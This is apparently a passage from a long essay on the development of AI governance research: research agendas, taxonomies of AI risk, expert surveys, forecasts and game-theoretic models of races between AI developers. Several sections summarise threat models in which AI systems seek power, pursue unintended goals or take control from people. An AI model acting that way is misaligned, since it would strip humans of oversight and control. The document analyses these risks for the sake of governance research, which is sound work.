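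Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi studied earlier proposals for the international control of powerful technology. The best known is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. Dafoe listed eleven lessons, including that radical proposals are possible, that scientists can have real political power, that secrecy makes people's judgements much worse, and that cooperation depends on trust. An adviser could use these lessons in a negotiation, but they do not show which of the four bodies governments should create, or how to build trust where there is none.

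One of Dafoe's questions in 2018 was whether AI systems could help people cooperate, for instance by mediating disputes. This question led to its own research agenda. Two years later he and several co-authors, including Edward Hughes and Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which the *GovAI Annual Report 2020* lists among the main publications. Dafoe also helped to found the Cooperative AI Foundation, but the work had not yet produced a policy.

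### Written answers or experienced people

Dafoe (2020) argued in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* that research is valuable when it produces something that helps executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state make good decisions about AI in the future. By September 2020, he thought that finding answers was not the main reason to do this research.

Dafoe contrasted two models of how research creates value. In the product model, the value lies in written answers to specific questions. This suits work such as research on a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what a successful result would be. In the field-building model, most of the value lies in what researchers gain along the way, including expertise, contacts, public authority and a supply of trained newcomers. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these gains and not from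 the written product. For technical safety research, he put the written product's share higher, though still below half.

This estimate could change a funder's choices. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 units, 20 from its paper and 80 from the people it trains and the reputation it gives them. A visiting expert who writes an excellent paper and then leaves the field may provide only the 20, while a newcomer who writes a paper worth 10 and then stays may provide 90. But Dafoe thought that aiming for good papers might still be the best way to train people and build their reputation, so a poor paper could reduce the 80 as well.

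Dafoe doubted written answers mainly because circumstances change too much. He said any attempt to solve the problem of international control many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail". H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe, the rules of the new United Nations and the characters of a few individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, nearly stopped it. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted the plan and argued for it badly. Nobody in the 1930s could have written a plan that allowed for all this,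 but people who had thought hard about the problem would have been better prepared.

If Dafoe was right, the research mattered mainly for a different reason from the one Flynn gave. Every step in Flynn's argument, from clearer questions to policy, depends on results that people can pass on to others. In the example above, a research programme would keep about four-fifths of its value even if its papers never produced a clear direction.

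Flynn and Dafoe also had different reasons for preparing. Flynn was waiting for the strategic picture to clear. Dafoe expected a crisis or a negotiation to force a decision before it did, and he wanted experts with access to those in power to draw up a plan then. Dafoe's account has no point at which the research is finished and the policy work can start.

Flynn could reply that he was asking for a direction, not a blueprint. Wells had no workable plan, but his broad idea reached Szilard, who acted on it. Some of the value that Dafoe saw outside the written product was also a kind of clarity, since he said he had learned a great deal about international control but found it hard to put into writing. Such knowledge is useful to an adviser in a meeting, but it does little for the hundreds of people Flynn wanted to mobilise, who would not be at the meeting.

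The 80% figure is Dafoe's personal judgement, and he did not explain how he reached it. He was directing GovAI at the time, and a centre that trains people would benefit if funders accepted the estimate. But he pointed out that researchers normally have a reason to exaggerate the value of their written results, because a concrete story about what a project will find helps them win grants. He added that the product model becomes more suitable as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent, so the share could fall over time.

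GovAI's growth gives the estimate some support. It had five full-time researchers in 2018, and a core team of seven and 16 affiliates by the end of 2019. The course AGI Safety Fundamentals had parts of the 2018 agenda, *AI Governance*, recorded for its fourth week. Leung, who had reviewed Flynn's post, later worked at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

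Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind in 2021. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had already been advising two of the company's founders informally, but that from inside he could understand their decisions better and reach more of the people who made them. His reasoning was close to that of the forum reader who had told Flynn that people learn how institutions work by joining them.

These careers are only weak evidence. Able people who entered a tiny field early might have reached senior posts whatever they had studied, and a list of successful alumni leaves out everyone who gained no influence. The careers also do not show that these people's research improved the advice they gave.

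### Mapping the field again

Matthijs Maas had compiled most of the reading list that Flynn recommended in 2017. In his literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas (2023) found that the field still suffered from "a lack of internal and external clarity" about its research programmes, and he hoped the review would help to "disentangle and consolidate" it.

Maas sorted the work into three types. Some researchers clarify the problem, for example by estimating when advanced AI will arrive and who will build it. Others identify the options, meaning who could act and what tools they have. The rest propose policies. He found more organised work on the problem than on concrete proposals, as one would expect if researchers had followed Flynn's advice to understand the situation first. He also listed a dozen names for different forms of advanced AI, from "strong AI" to "highly capable foundation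 models", so the field had not settled its basic vocabulary.

Maas estimated that his review covered at most about 70% of the work on many questions, partly because much important research was unpublished. Brundage had made the same complaint in 2017.

But the lack of clarity was different in 2023. The field had very few papers when Brundage wrote, and by the time of Maas's review it had so many that newcomers struggled to see how they fitted together. These papers included proposals for licensing AI developers, pausing development and creating new international institutions. The review therefore supports Flynn's view that the questions were hard to sort out, but gives much less support to the idea that nobody could make specific proposals until someone had sorted them.

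The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had moved from technical research towards policy and public communication, set out the questions again in May 2025. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team listed about 400 of them and arranged most of them under four possible futures:

- Countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use it to halt work on the most advanced systems.
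- The US government races to build advanced AI and to establish control over it worldwide.
- Private companies continue with little government interference.
- Countries slow one another down by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

Unlike Dafoe, who had left researchers to choose, the team favoured one future, the halt. It rated each future for the risks of misuse, war, lasting tyranny and losing control of AI, and the halt scored at least as well as the others on all four. These ratings, which are the team's own judgements, gave it a reason to concentrate on the off switch.

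Several of the questions that the team gave as examples resemble Dafoe's.

| Subject | Asked in 2018 | Asked in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races between countries | How could countries avoid a race or end one? | What could reduce racing between nations? | Very little |
| Who is ahead | How are talent, data and computing power distributed, and how fast is this changing? | How can anyone measure the US lead in AI capabilities? | Narrower |
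| The role of the state | When would and should a state take control of AI research? | Which dangerous capabilities will the government want to control alone, and when might they appear? | More precise |
| International control | Would great powers give enough authority to a global inspection agency? | What computing power must governments monitor during a halt? | Much more precise, but takes an agreement for granted |
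| Sabotage | No separate question | How might countries sabotage each other's projects, and would this lead to escalation? | New |

About a quarter of the team's 31 examples concern chips or computing power, which Dafoe had treated mainly as something to measure. None is about unemployment, inequality or humanity's common values, all of which were important parts of his 2018 agenda.

A few questions had advanced because the facts had become clearer. In 2018 Dafoe asked how much AI systems' performance improves with more data and computing power. In his later interview, he could point to scaling laws, regular patterns that seem to let people predict some measures of performance years in advance. Machine-learning researchers found these patterns by training models of different sizes, and governance researchers benefited from the result without having to do any disentangling themselves.

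Other questions became more precise because the team had already chosen a strategy. It is hard to say which chips governments should monitor without knowing what the monitoring is for, and the team had decided that it was to prepare for a halt. Flynn had expected the reverse, with clear questions coming first and leading to a strategic direction. Even so, the team described many of its questions as "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects", so other researchers would have to narrow them further before starting work.

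Precision gained in this way also has a drawback. The team argued that an off switch would help against terrorism and other security threats even if its fears about losing control of AI were mistaken, but an exact account of how to enforce a halt will be of little use to someone who expects governments never to agree to one.

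## Sorting the ways advanced AI might arrive

Whether an off switch, or any other large measure, would do good depends partly on how advanced AI arrives. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* sketched two extremes. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the Industrial Revolution, or sudden breakthroughs might take it from roughly its 2017 level to systems more capable than humans at nearly everything. It said the real path would probably not look much like either.

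The economist Robin Hanson, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the engineer Eric Drexler had each described a different path to advanced AI. They had struggled to explain their views to one another, partly because terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were vague. Garfinkel wanted a taxonomy that would let people say which scenarios a given policy would help in. He also asked whether anyone could cleanly separate near-term issues, such as autonomous weapons, from long-term ones.

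### Services instead of agents

Drexler (2019) answered at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for FHI. He pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each built for a limited task. Earlier writers had mostly pictured an agent, a system that pursues goals in the world, and expected it to rewrite itself until it was far more intelligent than any person. A translation service might draw on vast knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends with the translation, so it has no reason to plan beyond that. Drexler called the collection Comprehensive AI Services because it would include the service of developing new services.

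He argues that this could still produce very fast progress. If AI gradually lets people automate and speed up every human task, that includes the tasks people still do in AI research. AI will therefore speed up all of AI research, even if no single machine ever improves itself.

Drexler separated two ideas that people usually treated as one, rapid progress and self-improving agents. The difference matters for policy. Fear of a self-improving agent might lead someone to watch a few secretive projects. Someone who accepts Drexler's model would instead track how much of their research AI companies had automated, and would want them to test each product before releasing it. Drexler thought AI services carried risks too, since they could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

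Drexler also thought developers would have little reason to build general-purpose agents, because services could do the same work. AI companies have since built agents that operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These products do not refute his model, which allows for agents with stable, limited tasks. But the more kinds of agent the model allows for, the harder it is to test.

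### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, classified harms by their causes more than by the type of machine. Analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risks, which come from the incentives and pressures that surround a technology. A harm counts as an accident or misuse if one more careful engineer or less malicious user would have prevented it, and as structural if the danger would have been about as great anyway.

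Their historical example is the First World War. European railway schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start and widen the war, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

A more recent example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

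Better engineering can prevent accidents, and limits on access can prevent misuse, but structural risks call for rules that bind all competitors at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted historians and social scientists to join the discussion of AI policy, and wanted people to start thinking about international institutions while things were calm. But the Uber crash fits more than one of their categories, because a flawed braking system, a reckless decision and commercial pressure all contributed to it. The scheme is more useful as a checklist of causes than as a way to sort whole futures.

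### Six arguments for the same conclusion

Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, had just been to a conference on advanced AI, where he noticed how much people's reasons for worrying differed. He counted at least six arguments, and thought that a person could accept any one of them without the others:

- A superintelligent system with a badly specified goal would seize control in order to pursue it.
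- Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, nobody knows how to build a system that tries to do it.
- Economic competition would put AI systems in charge of most companies and wealth, until people could no longer correct them.
- No person or institution can safely hold great power for thousands of years, even with an obedient AI.
- People would use powerful AI to build weapons, keep dictators in power or attack infrastructure, or would make disastrous mistakes with it.
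- AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or will make humans the second most intelligent species, so it is worth finding out how to steer it.

The arguments call for different work. Security experts can help with attacks on infrastructure, but not with a machine that misunderstands its goal. Ngo considered the variety of arguments a slight warning sign, because people who keep a conclusion while changing their reasons for it may be rationalising. But he also offered a comparison, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people might have worried about deliberate use, accidental use, a runaway chain reaction or political instability. They would have been right to worry, even though their reasons differed and the runaway chain reaction turned out not to be a danger.

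Ngo concluded that the AI safety community was "still confused about the very problem we are facing", and he asked for more descriptions of how people might deploy advanced AI. Garfinkel had asked for much the same in 2017. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he supported the field's growth but wanted much better analysis before he would urge people to leave other good work to join it.

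Ngo later decided that badly specified goals, unintended goals, economic competition and the arrival of a more intelligent species were all parts of one argument, and that his post no longer separated the arguments satisfactorily. Flynn had written that good disentanglement was easy to recognise once someone had finished it. But a forum moderator had promoted Ngo's post as a good and useful classification, and Ngo came to disagree.

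### One policy under three perspectives

The closest thing to the taxonomy that Garfinkel wanted came from Dafoe in September 2020, in the essay that also contained his two models of how research creates value. He distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI:

- *Superintelligence.* One or a few AI agents become vastly more capable than people, perhaps very quickly. The priority is to help the groups most likely to build them to do so safely.
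- *Ecology.* Many kinds of AI system exist side by side, including agents, services and automated companies. Together they may surpass people at important tasks without any single moment of takeover. Drexler's services are one version of this.
- *General-purpose technology.* AI resembles steam power, electricity or computers, and changes economies, armies and governments through many ordinary uses. Existing institutions then matter a great deal, and there are many places to act.

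The last perspective partly answers Garfinkel's question about near-term and long-term issues. Better sensors and cyberweapons could make a country's nuclear forces easier to find or disable, which might make nuclear war more likely long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Dafoe saw value in all three perspectives and recommended a varied portfolio of work. He admitted that this made priorities harder to set, because many more areas now merited some attention.

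Flynn had listed a national AI laboratory among the policies that nobody could yet judge. Dafoe did not apply his perspectives to this policy, but they can show what the judgement depends on. Suppose a government merges its country's leading developers into one project and bans anyone else there from building comparable systems.

| Perspective | Main benefits | Main harms | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
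| Superintelligence | Developers at home stop cutting corners to beat one another; safety and security experts work in one place | Rival countries may rush to catch up; whoever runs the project gains enormous power | Good if rivals hold back, bad if they race |
| Ecology | Less commercial pressure to sacrifice safety and other values | Fewer independent systems to check one another | Slightly bad |
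| General-purpose technology | More public money for basic research | Useful applications spread more slowly; surveillance becomes easier; economic and military power is more concentrated | Bad |

Some invented figures show where the overall effect changes sign. From the superintelligence perspective, let the project be worth 40 units if rival countries hold back and −60 if they respond by racing. If *r* is the chance that they race, its expected value is

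40 × (1 − *r*) − 60 × *r* = 40 − 100*r*.

This is positive only if *r* is below 40%. Let the project be worth −10 from the ecology perspective and −30 from the general-purpose technology perspective. Someone who gives the superintelligence perspective a weight of *s*, and divides the rest equally between the other two, would value the project at

*s* × (40 − 100*r*) − 20 × (1 − *s*).

| Chance that rivals race (*r*) | Weight on superintelligence (*s*) above which the project does good |
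|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 40% or more | None |

This sorting allows the kind of statement Garfinkel wanted, that a national project would help if superintelligent agents are on their way and rivals hold back, but not if rivals race or if AI spreads as electricity did. The statement depends on the details of the policy, since a public laboratory that left companies free to compete would avoid most of the harms but also lose most of the benefits.

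The weights also depend partly on the policy. A government that feared a sudden leap to superintelligence might make one more likely by gathering talent and computing power in one place. Garfinkel allowed for this when he suggested that people might try to steer towards one scenario and away from another.

### How far researchers agreed

By 2021 there were at least seven well-known stories about how AI systems might take control from people. They differ mainly in whether AI improves suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems pursue. A government's plan to regulate only after serious accidents, for example, might work if many flawed systems did visible damage as they spread slowly through the economy, but it would fail if a single system became superintelligent before anyone noticed a problem.

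Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tried to find out which stories experts believed. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term potential. They then gave a probability for each of five causes:

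- "Superintelligence", in which a single system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- several systems that people have accidentally trained to seek influence, and that fail catastrophically once they are capable enough
- systems that pursue easily measured targets in place of what people care about, so that people permanently lose some influence over the future
- a war between humans that AI has made worse
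- deliberate misuse of AI

They could also choose "other scenarios". The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other".

Individual answers varied greatly, even though those medians were similar across scenarios. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more.

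The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the option. Clarke and colleagues offered a benchmark for this figure. Imagine that respondents had split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different option. The mean for every option would be 1/6, and the average distance from it would be

1/6 × 5/6 + 5/6 × 1/6 ≈ 28 percentage points.

The disagreement was therefore about one-third to two-thirds of what total polarisation would have produced. Respondents were also unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

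Respondents agreed somewhat more on the general kind of danger. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. But the list of scenarios that researchers had been debating was clearly incomplete, since "other scenarios" had the highest median of any option and most of the ones respondents described had no public write-up.

Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues noted that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, roughly the period since Flynn's post. Conceptual work in those years had widened the range of futures that researchers took seriously.

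The survey's scenarios overlapped, and nearly all the respondents worked on AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence about the views of people who expect no catastrophe. The survey also didn't ask which policies would help. But the answers varied enough that they could easily lead to different decisions. The middle half of respondents gave "Superintelligence" between 5% and 20%. In the example above, anyone with weights like these would reject the national project, even if no rival ever responded. A respondent who gave "Superintelligence" 70% might support the project. The comparison is rough, because "Superintelligence" in the survey is narrower than Dafoe's perspective, but people could clearly accept the same taxonomy and still choose opposite policies.

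Researchers agreed more on a narrower question. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* had argued that a useful account of AI risk needs to model both how people will build powerful AI and how it leads to catastrophe. He thought no compelling examples existed yet. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by DeepMind's AGI safety team, reviewed the existing accounts and classified them by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The two causes were training feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour and a system that competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Five of the accounts combined both causes and ended with a system seeking power.

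The team members then agreed on their own account of what was most likely, which included both models Shah had asked for. They assumed people would build advanced AI by scaling up existing deep-learning models and refining them with human feedback. However, they all worked on the same team, and they had left out war and misuse. They also found that researchers still disagreed about how hard the problem was to solve, which is what a government would most need to know.

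### The dispute since 2025

Two publications in 2025 gave the disagreement its present form. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) described one possible future in detail, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027 its systems progress from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and another in which it slows down.

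In the scenario, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 because it is falling behind American companies. The United States has no national project at that point. This complicates the calculation above, which includes a foreign race among the harms of a national project. If rivals would race anyway, a government would not prevent a race by leaving its own companies alone, and the case against a national project is weaker.

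So much detail makes any single story unlikely to come true. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true but that specific hypotheses are still worth working out. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year for human-level AI, though its median estimates were somewhat later. It also allowed that the final stage might be up to about five times slower or faster. A delay of a few years would therefore not show that its general picture was wrong.

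In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) described a very different median outcome, close to Dafoe's general-purpose technology perspective. They wanted governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argued that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, which is the kind of conditional statement Garfinkel had hoped for.

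They developed the point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), arguing that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defences across society. The same objection would apply to a national project with a monopoly. But they did not rule out extraordinary measures in every future, warning that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into them later.

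Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that many readers accept their view of the economy but not their view of safety. Their economic argument is about slow changes in the labour market, and their safety argument is about resilience to misuse. Someone could expect AI to replace workers slowly and still fear what a few terrorists might do with it, so "normal" covers at least two claims that people can judge separately.

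Others reject the whole framework. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking and argues that superintelligent AI would change the world so much that better governance is urgent. That explanation of the essay's popularity, even if correct, would not show that its conclusion is false. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) instead criticises forecasters for treating advanced AI as a magical substance that will dissolve human institutions.

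Researchers now have many taxonomies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds another and cites seven broader ones, which draw on sources as different as academic literature, past incidents and government policies. But there is still no single scheme in which people with opposing views would all place themselves.

### Whether evidence or analysis narrowed the range

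Progress has ruled out one of Garfinkel's extremes, at least in its literal form. He imagined a jump from roughly the AI of 2017 to systems better than people at nearly everything. Since then, developers have produced several generations of language models with abilities between those levels. A sudden jump is still possible, but it would start from a much higher point.

Evidence also made it easier for DeepMind's safety team to agree. Its members could start from a particular kind of system because engineers had already built early versions of it. In 2017, researchers were still arguing about whether advanced AI would be an agent. Similarly, *AI 2027* bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

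The best case for conceptual work is that evidence has to be interpreted. Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* rose after OpenAI's 2025 release of GPT-5, which disappointed some people. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls this reaction strange and suggests that anyone GPT-5 persuaded might not have understood the thesis. It adds that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. More data will not settle such a dispute until someone works out which observations the two sides would predict differently.

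Analysis also showed that the original question confused speed with continuity. Garfinkel's extremes contrasted steady progress with a sudden jump, but progress can be both continuous and extremely fast. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes a forecast of this kind by Tom Davidson, in which people hand over large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of near-human ability. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without ever jumping. A government watching only for a sudden breakthrough could miss this kind of progress.

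Overall, evidence did more to rule out possibilities, while analysis mostly added new ones and clarified what to look for. Even Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, presented AI services as expanding the list of forms superintelligence might take. If this is right, more disentanglers in 2017 would have given the field better questions, but they could not have narrowed the range of possibilities nearly as much as the next few years of engineering did.

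The largest remaining disagreement is about what happens once AI does most AI research. Drexler identified this process in 2019, before anyone could observe much of it. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts as much less reliable from 2027 onwards because it expects AI's own contributions to research to change the trends behind those forecasts.

Governments already had nearly 20 national AI plans by February 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, before researchers had settled any of this. But a plan to fund research or train engineers can do some good in most of these futures. Creating a monopoly over AI development is much riskier. Flynn's caution was better founded there, because experts who agree on every row of the table above could still disagree about whether to create one.

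## Modelling a race between AI developers

The value of a national AI project depends heavily on whether it provokes rivals into racing, and Flynn had listed arms races among his entangled questions. But researchers already had a precise model of such races. When Wiblin asked in June 2017 for examples of progress in AI strategy, Brundage began with this mathematical model, which FHI had published almost four years earlier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed the worry that competitors would neglect safety numerically, by modelling how much safety a team would give up to win.

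### How the model works

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

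A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, as long as the AI is safe. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety *s*. The rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so it compares two outcomes:

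- If it overtakes, it wins with safety of about *s* − Δ, which is also the value it can expect.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*) × 0 = *s*(1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better for the rival if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest that does not tempt the rival to overtake. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

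Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3 and expect a payoff of almost 0.3 instead of nothing. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.2, where the rival could overtake only by abandoning all precautions and would gain nothing by doing so. The chance of disaster is then 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can stay at 0.4, because the rival can expect a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. The chance of disaster falls only to 60%.

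In the model, the danger depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. The paper suggests building trust between rivals, merging projects, and favouring technical approaches in which cutting corners saves little time.

### Why information about rivals can raise the danger

The most surprising result concerns what the teams know. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of *n* teams then has the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The two effects balance when

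*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, this comes to 1, so both teams choose total safety. Neither knows whether a small cut in safety would change who wins, and each would bear the extra risk if it won.

If the same teams can see each other's capabilities, they will sometimes find that they are almost level. A small cut in safety then decides the race, and the formula Δ/*e* gives a safety level close to zero. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

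| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing are safest in every row, but public information is not always the most dangerous case. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, as in the third row, teams are safer if they know everything than if they know only about themselves.

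The result complicates the case for inspections or a treaty, since both require developers to reveal what they can do. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this, and noted that secrecy can also make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Ten years later, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) returned to the question with a model in which a small lead does not guarantee victory. Rivals who see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information less risky than private information unless the race was highly decisive, meaning that small leads strongly affected who won. The 2013 model is maximally decisive because the highest score always wins. A government deciding whether to make AI companies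 disclose their progress would therefore need to know how decisive the real race is.

### What later models added

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why competition does not have the same effect in every industry. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive enough to keep standards tolerable.

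Suppose such a rule forbids competitors in the 2013 model from going below a safety level of 0.6. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, as before, the leader could choose 0.8 instead of 0.2, because the rival would have to break the rule to overtake. The calculation assumes that the government can measure safety and enforce the rule on every competitor, including foreign ones.

Askell and colleagues treated the rest of the problem as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. They listed five factors that make cooperation more likely: trust, large gains if everyone cooperates, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cuts corners alone, and large losses if everyone cuts corners.

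Some invented payoffs show how the factors interact. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. A company that is careful alone gets 0, and one that cuts corners alone gets 8. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from being careful and 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from cutting corners. Being careful is better if *p* is above 50%. If liability law reduces the 8 to 6, *p* only has to be above a third. But if cutting corners alone is worth 12, being careful is never better, however much the company trusts its rival.

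They recommended that companies correct misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward higher standards. Companies could do all of this while still competing on their products.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, applied similar reasoning to states. In their model, a state can deploy a technology at once or wait until it understands the risks better, but a rival that is behind may catch up while it waits. A close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state that is somewhat behind and very hostile to the leader may deploy a risky version because it has no other chance of winning, and it becomes more cautious if it catches up. A state that is only moderately hostile or too far behind tends to wait, and the danger rises when it catches up.

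Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon, with a 5% risk of disaster, or a powerful version, with a 20% risk. A disaster does 100 units of harm, and the extra power is worth 12 units. The powerful version adds 15 units of expected harm, so the state chooses the cautious one. If engineers then cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, it adds only 10 units, and the state deploys it. The engineers' safety work has tripled the risk that everyone faces, from 5% to 15%. They would have to get the powerful version's risk below 5% to make the world safer. This matters for Flynn's argument because funding safety research was one of the few things he thought governments could already do with confidence.

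Other researchers used models to examine particular policies, which is the kind of follow-up work that Flynn had predicted. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapted the 2013 model to study a promise to share extreme profits. If the winner must share, losing is less painful, which has much the same effect as lower enmity. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other technical discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

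### Assumptions that nobody has measured

None of these researchers could look up a value for the enmity between two AI companies, or for the time a particular precaution adds. Askell and colleagues conceded that being first might not be an advantage, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. They also doubted that the race had a definite end. If companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead, a loser can try again, which the 2013 model does not allow.

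*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a far more detailed model with the same weakness. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to making AI more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%, mainly because safety researchers would have more time.

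The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the results illustrative. In the model, most of the extra speed comes from the companies' desire to beat one another. Gan inferred the strength of that desire by assuming that racing companies use half their computing power to improve capabilities, then working out how much they would have to care about winning to do so. A different assumption about that share would change the answer.

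The direction of an effect is sometimes more reliable than its size. In both the 2013 model and Gan's, more competitors usually mean more danger, and in Gan's, restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. But even the direction can depend on what is being modelled. Gan finds that companies would slow down if they all published their technical findings immediately, which seems to contradict the 2013 result about information. In the 2013 model, however, a team learns only how strong its rival is, while a company in Gan's model also gets the findings that made its rival strong, so nobody can stay ahead.

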